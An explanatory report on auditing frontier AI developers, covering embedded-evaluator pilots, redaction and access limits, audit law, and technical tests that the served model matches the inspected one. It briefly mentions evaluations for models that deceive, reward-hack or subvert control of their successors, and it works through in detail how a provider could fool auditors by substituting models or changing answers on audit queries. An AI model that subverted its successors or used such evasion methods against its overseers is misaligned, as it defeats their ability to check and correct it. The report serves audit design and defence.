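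Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff are to examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. They get access to a handful of models with unedited reasoning, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with selected internal evaluations and many transcripts. Transluce says this access isn't comparable to an employee's.

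OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks, but Transluce takes no fee. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

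Transluce has editorial control over its report, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. But Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about internal-only models. This restriction is serious because some of the worst risks may arise before a company releases a model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a misaligned model that, while in use inside the company, tries to corrupt its successor. If Transluce found evidence of such behaviour in an internal model, it could not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee would still learn of it, since the committee receives the unredacted findings.

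Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They planned to examine whether training rewards subversion, whether evaluations can provoke it, whether it occurs during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it.

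Within three weeks, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about what this covered. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as "one part of one model's training" (quoted in Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits on access could prevent Apollo from determining whether the models can act against users.

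Apollo's announcement had mentioned "scoped rules of access", a phrase vague enough that both sides could have agreed to it in good faith. But if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo would have access to only part of one training run. Internal use is not part of training, so that access can't show whether models misbehave while staff use them. Apollo might then do everything OpenAI allows and still have nothing to report on one of its four questions.

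### Why auditors need to describe their limits

Apollo Research could complain in public because OpenAI had agreed to let it explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the pilot. Without it, the public might have learned of the restriction only months later, from gaps in the final report, or not at all.

A simple calculation shows why readers need this information. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden fault. An auditor then looks for the fault and reports finding nothing. Let *d* be the detection rate, the chance that this auditor would have found the fault if it were there, and assume that the auditor never raises a false alarm. The chance that the model has the fault is now:

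*P*(fault, given nothing found) = 0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.1 × (1 − *d*) + 0.9)

With wide access and a *d* of 0.8, the result is about 2%. With narrow access and a *d* of 0.1, it is about 9%, barely lower than before the audit. The auditor could write "we found nothing" in both cases, so readers can't tell whether the audit was worth much unless they know what the auditor was able to examine.

The right to publish takes different forms in practice. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

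Such statements are also useful when there is little to disclose. In a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. In the public version, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, unless otherwise noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The November assessment lacks this assurance, so a reader can see that something has changed.

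A redaction statement covers only what the auditor saw but couldn't publish. Transluce's terms go further, because it will report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers will then know about some of the evidence Transluce never saw. But neither kind of statement can cover a document the company never mentioned.

### Trade secrets and security

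Companies hold information back for two main reasons. Anthropic explains that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators the information and have them publish evidence and conclusions. In a post on X, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the November redactions. He admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

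That defence is plausible for this assessment. Evidence that AI is speeding up research also partly shows how to speed it up, and competitors would surely read it. The argument would be much weaker for a record of how often a monitoring system failed, which might embarrass a company without helping a rival build anything. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and outsiders can't check it against the removed text.

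The security argument is that access itself creates risk. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator with deep access could leak details of a model's design or misuse a version without safeguards, and that someone who works for several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Attackers also target auditors. METR (2026) reports that thieves stole a key to public models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit, and that in May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information got out, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

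METR also limits what its own people know. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, unreleased models have codenames, and only the researchers directly involved may know which developer they are working with.

Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, temporary accounts and records of every file an evaluator opens. If so, security is a better reason for controlling where auditors work than for limiting what they see. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have put evaluators on company equipment. But a company that keeps logs to guard against theft can also use them to see which files the auditor has been reading, and Meta's staff in Japan needed little more than a list of search terms to clean up what regulators would find.

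Company staff also have to spend time preparing and supervising deep access. Charnock and colleagues suggest that standard terms and a single liaison would reduce this burden. The staff time is a modest expense compared with the several million dollars a year that a high-assurance audit might require.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and Gyges thinks METR has too few staff. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with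 comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

METR's finances are more reassuring, since it is funded by donations and took no payment for the November assessment. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude those who hold Anthropic equity or depend on the company financially or operationally. But AI companies give METR free use of their models, which it needs for much of its other research, so a company could still hurt METR by withdrawing that access.

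The published record gives some evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research, from February 2026, and found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It also drew on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that anyone had automated a key field with the model. Such outside evidence is a good defence against selective disclosure, but an auditor who has only the company's documents lacks it. However, the model was already in use, and nobody yet knows how METR or Anthropic would behave if a bad finding threatened a valuable release.

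Gyges has a point about staffing. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do about 27 weeks of one person's work. That may be enough to examine one claim closely, but it isn't enough to monitor a whole company.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgments that others can't examine. This problem would remain even if auditors were fully independent, because the science of measuring whether an AI system might escape human control is young and has no settled methods. An accountant can apply known rules to private books and publish an opinion, but an evaluator of loss-of-control risk often has to decide what the rules should be.

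Apollo Research would organise embedded evaluations around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or falsify. Cotra doubts that companies make claims structured enough for this. Both could be right, because a company can write a testable claim about how often its monitors catch a known attack, but nobody can yet write one that settles whether its next model will be loyal. For judgments like the one about loyalty, giving the full evidence to a second, separate group of experts would be better than relying on one evaluator. Transluce's right to send unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee comes close to this, but the committee belongs to the foundation behind the company under review.

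### Legal powers and voluntary promises

Auditors depend on contracts because the law gives them few rights of access. The strongest power of access, in Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, belongs to the European Commission. Its AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model if the information it has already requested is insufficient to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that doesn't provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

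The article doesn't mention weights or activations, although its wording may be broad enough to cover them. An auditor appointed by the Commission would have legal backing for requests that METR or Apollo can only negotiate. The article gives no such power to private auditors or to evaluators whom a company invites under the Code of Practice.

In the United States, the main instrument is a pledge by companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards exist. The reported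 agreement sets a deadline for hiring auditors but no minimum for what they may see or publish, so a company could comply by hiring an auditor on narrow terms.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. The Act doesn't require them to hire an auditor or grant any particular access. A company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents the Act makes it publish, but it must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

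The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects the developer's own employees who work on such risks when they report serious dangers. An embedded evaluator employed by METR or Apollo would probably have to rely on the contract with the developer for similar protection.

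## Checking that the inspected model is the one in use

An auditor's findings about a model's weights apply to the model customers use only if it runs on the same weights, and access to the weights doesn't show that it does.

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place, but it came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, as Meta's announcement mentioned, and Meta had released a different version. Researchers who downloaded the released model soon noticed that it answered quite differently. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the submitted model was customised to appeal to human voters, and the released version later ranked 32nd.

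The votes were genuine, but they were for a version of Maverick that nobody could download. The mismatch came out quickly because Meta had published the weights of the other version, so outsiders could run it themselves. If Meta had offered Maverick only through its own API, outsiders would have had no independent copy for comparison.

### Innocent differences

Even an honest developer may not serve exactly the file that its researchers would give an auditor. Developers often save money by storing weights at lower precision, a practice called *quantization*. In a 4-bit version, a weight of 0.7312 must be rounded to one of 16 values. The compressed model usually gives similar answers, but it is a different file with a different hash.

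Other differences, such as a changed system prompt, don't affect the weights. A *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's model Grok ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. An auditor who hashed Grok's weights would not have detected the altered prompts.

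Filters and routing also change what customers see, for example when a service switches to a lighter model at busy times. Faulty software can make even the right model give bad answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that kept its software from choosing the most likely next words. Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the bug went undetected for weeks.

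The auditor and the developer should agree before testing starts on which differences between the inspected model and the one in use are permitted. Otherwise the developer can offer an innocent explanation for almost any mismatch.

### What a published hash secures

A developer can bind itself to one version of a file by publishing a *commitment*. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives two requirements. The commitment must be *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the file, and *binding*, so that nobody can feasibly find a second file that fits it. One common construction adds a secret random number to the hash:

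*c* = *H*(*r*, *W*)

*W* is the file of weights, *r* is the random number, *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256, and *c* is the value the developer publishes. Without *r*, anyone who suspected the developer was using a particular open model could hash that model and compare the result with *c*.

An audit could use the commitment like this:

1. On 1 March the developer publishes *c*.
2. The developer gives the auditor *r* and access to the file. The auditor hashes them with software the auditor trusts and checks that the result is *c*. If the developer's own software does the hashing, the auditor is only reading a number off a screen.
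3. The auditor loads the model from that file and inspects it.
4. From March to June the auditor collects answers from the public service and tests whether the committed weights could have produced them.

The hash secures the first three steps, but it doesn't show which file the public servers loaded. The committed weights could stay in storage while customers use a different model. Step 4 therefore needs a different kind of evidence and presents most of the difficulty.

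*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider commits to the full-precision model. If customers get a 4-bit version, the auditor must either treat every answer as suspect or tolerate differences as large as those compression causes. It would be better for the developer to commit to the exact file in service, along with the system prompt, software settings and routing rules.

A cryptographic proof that each answer came from the committed weights would link the inspected model to the one in use, but it requires a lot of computation. Methods that need less computation test a sample of answers.

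### Comparing two sets of answers

Language models usually choose each next *token* (a word or word fragment) at random, according to the probabilities they have calculated. The same model can therefore answer the same prompt in many ways, and a single answer seldom shows which model wrote it. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference copy and to the public service, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from one model. Their measure is the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

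MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

Here *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the reference copy to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two answers from the service, and E means the average over many such pairs. The function *k* measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a *k* that counts the positions where both answers have the same token.

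Suppose the reference copy outputs "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while the service returns each half the time. Two answers from the reference copy match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.5, as does an answer from the reference copy with one from the service. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if the service returned "yes" and "no" as often as the reference copy does.

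The discrepancy between two small samples is rarely exactly zero, even when the models are identical. To measure this chance variation, the auditor draws two samples from the reference copy, calculates their discrepancy, and repeats this a thousand times. If the discrepancy between the reference copy's sample and the service's is larger than 95% of those values, the auditor concludes that the models differ, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm.

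Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt from each side. The test's median *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed models and models with a hidden watermark in their text. Power was much lower when the only difference was storing numbers in 16 bits instead of 32. The test always detected swaps between different models, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it detected about three in four. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

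In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 commercial *endpoints* (each one company's service for one model) across nine companies and four Llama models. Eleven gave answers detectably different from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. On one task, its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

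A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why. Compression, a system prompt or a faulty setting could each be the cause. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports weaker results for the method. On smaller models, its power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve by chance. Genuine copies of the same model could also look quite different when run on different software.

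Newer tests are good at detecting when a service has replaced the whole model. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by which facts fall just inside or outside its knowledge. It detected all 155 substitutions tried across 16 endpoints and raised no false alarms on 16 controls. But *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which examined 24 endpoints run by resellers, cautions that a match on such a test supports a claim about which model is answering but can't prove it.

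All these comparisons need a trustworthy reference. The auditor can download the weights of an open model, but for a closed model has to generate the reference answers from the committed file. If the developer supplied those answers, the auditor would be checking one of the developer's artifacts against another.

### Detecting small changes through an interface

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend continuously monitoring how a company's API behaves. This was too expensive to do widely until recently, when French teams with some members in common developed two methods that make it cheap.

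In the first, Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" every hour and record the probabilities it assigns to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little, so the method compares averages over many requests. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and at GPT-4.1 prices it would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint. Over more than four months, the team found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. When they asked providers for an explanation, two refused to give details and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities.

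The second method needs only the model's answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026) use the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so a tiny change to the weights usually makes no visible difference. But for a few prompts, two tokens are practically tied as the most likely, and rounding differences make the model alternate between them. A slight change to the weights tends to break the tie and stop the alternation. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a prompt grows without limit if its top tokens are exactly tied and vanishes if they are not.

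The auditor finds such prompts by sending many short random inputs three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Five of these prompts, sent three times each, are enough for a check. The method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87. AUC is the chance that a changed model gets a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. In 23 days, the method found lasting changes on 8 of 53 commercial endpoints. One change matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

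Fine-tuning on one subject tends to shift a model's answers on others, so the monitor might detect a backdoor that a developer added by ordinary fine-tuning after the inspection, even if nobody had typed the trigger. It would be less likely to detect a change made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. In one small model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 1/3,000 as much as an ordinary step did.

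Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so an alarm is mainly a reason to investigate further. Both also compare the service with its own past, so they would not detect a wrong model that had been in use since monitoring began. The second method also requires access to the first token the model writes, and it failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning.

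### Re-running answers on the committed weights

A more precise test checks individual answers against the committed weights. The auditor feeds a live prompt and its answer into the committed model and checks at each position whether the model would have produced that token. The model can process a finished answer all at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating it.

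The auditor cannot rely on an exact match, even from the same model, because computers round and the result depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. The order in which graphics chips add numbers varies with the chip model, the software and how many other customers' requests they are processing. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. Comparing hashes of the activations would therefore be useless, and the auditor has to allow some disagreement and decide how much.

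Their main method, Token-DiFR, reduces the disagreement by fixing the randomness. Computers generate random numbers from a starting number called a *seed*, so two computers with the same seed draw the same numbers. Many systems choose a token by adding random noise to each candidate's score and taking the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can repeat this choice and measure how far the returned token fell short:

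*δ* = max over *i* of (*ℓᵢ* + *T gᵢ*) − (*ℓₐ* + *T gₐ*)

*ℓᵢ* is the committed model's score for token *i*, *gᵢ* is the noise for that token, *T* is the temperature, and *a* is the token in the live answer. Suppose "cat" scores 2.0 and "dog" 1.5, the seed produces noise of 0.1 for "cat" and 0.9 for "dog", and the temperature is 1. The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the committed model would output "dog". *δ* is zero if the live answer contains "dog" and 0.3 if it contains "cat". Rounding could explain one small gap like this, but large or frequent gaps suggest a different model or different settings.

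With honest services, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method separated a 4-bit version from the original with an AUC above 0.999 after 300 tokens. An auditor who can accept false alarms in at most 1% of cases needs closer to 1,000. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory took several thousand tokens. The developer doesn't have to do any extra computation, and Karvonen and colleagues estimate that generating text costs a few dollars per million tokens.

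Fewer tokens are enough if the developer also supplies an *activation fingerprint*, a compact summary of the numbers inside the model as it wrote the answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest last-layer activations once every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs large values least. It packs them into 258 bytes, about a thousandth of the size of the full set of last-layer activations. Recording them added 0.26 milliseconds per token. In the team's own tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm, even when the answer was generated and checked on different chips. Ong and colleagues expect slight fine-tuning and small prompt changes to be much harder to catch, and they found only a small margin between 8-bit and 16-bit versions.

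Karvonen and colleagues' version, Activation-DiFR, shortens each side's list of activations by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. The auditor then measures the distance between the two shortened lists. This method detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from four tokens, and needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the committed model processed the text, not that it wrote it. Token-DiFR tests whether the model wrote the text, but requires a known sampling seed.

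### How much disagreement to allow

The tolerance for rounding can also hide small changes. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs on two types of chip, Token-DiFR could not reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B-A3B, even with 10,000 tokens. When the auditor used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough. One popular software package disagreed with the reference about as much as a mildly compressed model did, so the team left it out of its main definition of honest service, though another auditor could reasonably have included it. An auditor should therefore ask for the developer's exact hardware and software, and set the tolerance before seeing any results.

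One team tried this check on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, using temperature zero, which requires no seed, and checking about 500,000 tokens from each service. Groq's answers were close to the full-precision reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three diverged more, but two were using an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the gap. A provider could pass this check by treating temperature-zero requests differently from ordinary ones.

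Frontier models are harder to test this way because the re-run needs the committed file loaded on a computer the auditor can trust, and the auditor usually can't take the weights away. The developer would also have to supply everything the model read and wrote for each sampled answer, including the system prompt and any hidden reasoning.

Requiring developers to commit to this material before they know about an audit can limit their opportunity to adjust it. Under *IMMACULATE*, the provider sends a commitment to the model's internal scores with every answer. The auditor identifies itself and demands a proof only after receiving the commitment, so the provider can't tailor the scores to the audit. Storing the scores takes about a kilobyte per token, even for the largest open models.

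### Rare substitutions and chosen users

All these tests become weaker when the service uses the wrong model only some of the time. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe such a service as a mixture:

*Q* = (1 − *ε*) *P* + *ε R*

An auditor can test whether a service is substituting another model for the advertised one by requesting random numbers or strings, because each model's supposedly random output has its own patterns. When the substitute answered 30% of requests, this method detected it 85% of the time, on pairs of models selected because they could be told apart. The number of requests needed is roughly inversely proportional to the share that the substitute answers, so long as its answers stand out clearly.

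*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. It first adjusts for settings that affect every answer, then counts the remaining outliers. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 endpoints that served the advertised model. The table gives its chance of detecting a substitute for Qwen3.8-27B from 200 ordinary requests.

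| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% of requests | 25% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows show the same older model served by different companies, so the result depends on how a provider runs the substitute as well as on which model it is. The last row is the closest to a frontier audit, where the most likely substitute is the developer's own previous release or a model closely related to the current one. Doubling the requests to 400 didn't help at the 10% rate. Two older methods, including Gao and colleagues' test, had no power against 10% substitution in the settings *API-TAIL* tested.

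At lower rates of substitution, the auditor needs an impractical number of answers. Suppose the auditor's test flags 1% of the right model's answers and half of the substitute's. If the substitute answers one request in a hundred, the share of flagged answers rises from 1% to 1.49%. The auditor needs about 5,500 answers to detect that rise 95% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the substitute answers one request in a thousand, the auditor needs about 460,000. A test that never flagged the right model's answers would need far fewer, but at that rate it would still take about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of including even one from the substitute.

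Collecting more answers doesn't help if the developer chooses who gets the substitute. Suppose ordinary customers get the committed model and one government ministry gets another. An auditor who buys a million answers through ordinary accounts will receive none from the ministry's model, and every test will correctly show a match. The developer could also serve the committed model only to accounts it suspects belong to auditors, so test requests need to look like ordinary ones.

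The auditor can narrow this gap by sampling real customers' requests instead of sending new ones. The ministry could keep some of its requests and the answers it received, and submit them for re-running, if its contract gave it the necessary seeds or fingerprints. Otherwise the auditor has to sample from the developer's logs, so the result covers only the requests the developer recorded.

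## Testing behaviour without showing which queries are the test

A developer can run the model it committed to and still mislead an auditor by altering some of the answers before the auditor sees them. Godinot and colleagues worked out how few alterations this takes. They study a *provider* (whoever answers the queries) that uses a model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor sends a list of cases, the *audit set*, and measures the *demographic parity gap*, which is the share of one group that gets a yes minus the share of another group that does. The provider passes if the gap is no larger than an agreed tolerance *ε*.

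Let *d* be the model's real gap and *s* the size of the smaller group in the audit set. By Proposition 1 of the paper, the number of answers *m* that the provider must change to pass is at least:

*m* ≥ (|*d*| − *ε*) *s*

This follows because one changed answer moves a group's share by at most 1/*s*. Suppose the audit set has 200 men and 200 women, the model approves 112 of the men and 100 of the women, and the tolerance is 0.05. The gap is 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06, so the model fails. If the provider changes two of the men's approvals to refusals, the gap falls to 0.05 and the model passes. If the audit set had only 40 women and the approval rates were the same, changing one woman's refusal to an approval would be enough.

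To treat an auditor's queries differently, the provider has to know which ones they are, as Meta did once it had learned the Japanese regulators' search terms. Providers often know, because regulators usually have to announce an audit in advance.

### Canaries

One defence is to include queries whose true answers the auditor already holds. Godinot and colleagues call these *canaries*. If the provider changes the answer to a canary, the auditor notices. With *k* canaries in an audit set of *n* queries, the chance of catching a provider that changes *m* answers is:

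*P* = 1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)*ᵏ*

Here *q* is the chance that the provider can't tell a canary from an ordinary query. With 400 queries, 20 canaries and *q* = 1, a provider that changes two answers is caught about 10% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰), and one that changes forty is caught about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the provider can recognise half the canaries, the chance of catching forty changed answers drops to 64%. Catching small changes reliably takes many more canaries. For a 95% chance of catching two changed answers, about 310 of the 400 queries would have to be canaries.

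The auditor could get the true answers by paying people to label the cases or by querying the provider's public service. Labels from people are risky because an honest model also makes mistakes. Godinot and colleagues trained a model to predict whether defendants will reoffend, and it was right 67% of the time. With 50 canaries labelled by actual outcome, an honest provider of that model would seem to have changed about 17 answers. A canary therefore works best when the auditor knows how the real model answers, including its mistakes.

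### Why the auditor needs outside knowledge

Earlier researchers tried to audit models without canaries. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, introduced *manipulation-proofness*. An audit is manipulation-proof if the company can't later switch to a much less fair model that would have given the same answers. This is possible when the auditor knows that the model belongs to a simple family. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, showed that this protection fails for models with large capacity, which can give whatever answers the audit requires and behave differently elsewhere, with little loss of accuracy. They tested models for tabular data, but a language model has far more capacity than any of those.

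*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has a labelled dataset and suspects any provider whose answers disagree with the labels too often. The paper proves that this check is useless if the provider knows the dataset, because the provider can then pick answers that look both fair and accurate. Keeping the labels private helps, but only on easy tasks. When the task was recognising whether a celebrity was smiling in a photograph, the unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as the audit grew to 5,000 queries. On harder tasks, a provider could always hide some unfairness, because honest models make more errors there and answers the provider has changed can pass for errors.

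Checking answers against a second source is more promising. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the interface that a company provides for auditors with the one its users see. In the paper's simulation, a model predicted high incomes for women at 24% of the rate for men, but it appeared fair on the audit interface after the company changed about a third of women's negative results. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries against the user interface exposed the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor had to guess gender from first names and was right in 94.2% of cases. The estimate of that error rate has to come from an independent source, because a company could overstate it and pass off its changes as errors.

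### Retrieving the answers in secret

Godinot and colleagues' own protocol lets the provider know the possible questions but not which of them count. It runs in this order:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large *candidate set*, say 2,000 cases.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them and stores the answers.
3. The provider sends the auditor a *digest*, a short summary that binds it to those answers.
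4. The auditor picks 400 cases at random, adds the canaries, and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which they are.
5. The auditor computes the gap and checks the canaries.

Step 4 uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for fetching a record from a database without the host learning which one. Suppose the stored answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor writes the list (0, 0, 1, 0), with a 1 in the wanted position, and encrypts each number. The encryption allows the provider to multiply and add the numbers without reading them. The provider multiplies each number by the stored answer in the same position and adds the results: 0×0 + 0×1 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 1. The sum is still encrypted, and only the auditor can decrypt it.

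The provider might change its database of answers between retrievals. To guard against this, Godinot and colleagues use *VeriSimplePIR*, a scheme by de Castro and Lee (2024) that lets the auditor check every reply against a digest of the database. A plain hash would not work, because the auditor never holds the full database and so can't recompute the hash. Even if the provider creates the digest dishonestly, the digest binds it to one fixed database. One proof, prepared at the start, covers any number of retrievals until a reply fails the check.

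The retrieval overhead is small. With 128 kilobytes of stored answers, enough for about a million yes-or-no decisions, one retrieval took about a millisecond. With 8 gigabytes, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes of traffic. These figures exclude the one-time set-up and the work of running the model on the whole candidate set.

### How much harder cheating becomes

A provider that doesn't know the audit set has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with some margin in case the auditor draws an unlucky sample. Theorem 1 gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − *δ*:

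*m* ≥ (|*d*| − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*δ*)/*s*)) *S*

*S* is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set, and *d* is now the gap over that set. Suppose there are 2,000 balanced candidates and 400 balanced audit queries, the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, and the provider wants a 95% chance of passing. The square-root term is about 0.21, so the provider must change about (0.01 + 0.21) × 1,000 = 220 answers. Twenty perfect canaries would catch this 90% of the time, compared with 10% when the provider knew the audit set.

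Nearly all of that improvement comes from the margin. Without the margin, the provider changes 10 of 2,000 answers, the same proportion as 2 of 400, so the canaries catch it just as rarely. It would pass about half the time, which a desperate company might accept. The theorem also gives a sufficient number of changes, and fewer may be enough. If both groups' approval rates are near one half, a normal approximation suggests that about 80 changes would give the same 95% chance of passing, and the canaries would catch the provider 56% of the time.

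The paper's experiments used three datasets and seven pairs of groups. Godinot and colleagues trained a model on each dataset, measured the gap between the groups in each pair, and used their formulas to calculate how many answers a provider would change to hide half of that gap. They did not test this with a provider trying to cheat a working auditor. The table shows three of the seven results, for 50 canaries that each had an 80% chance of going unrecognised.

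| Prediction and groups compared | Changes if the audit set is known | Changes if it is hidden | Chance of detection, known and hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68%, 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20%, 36% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5%, 2.8% |

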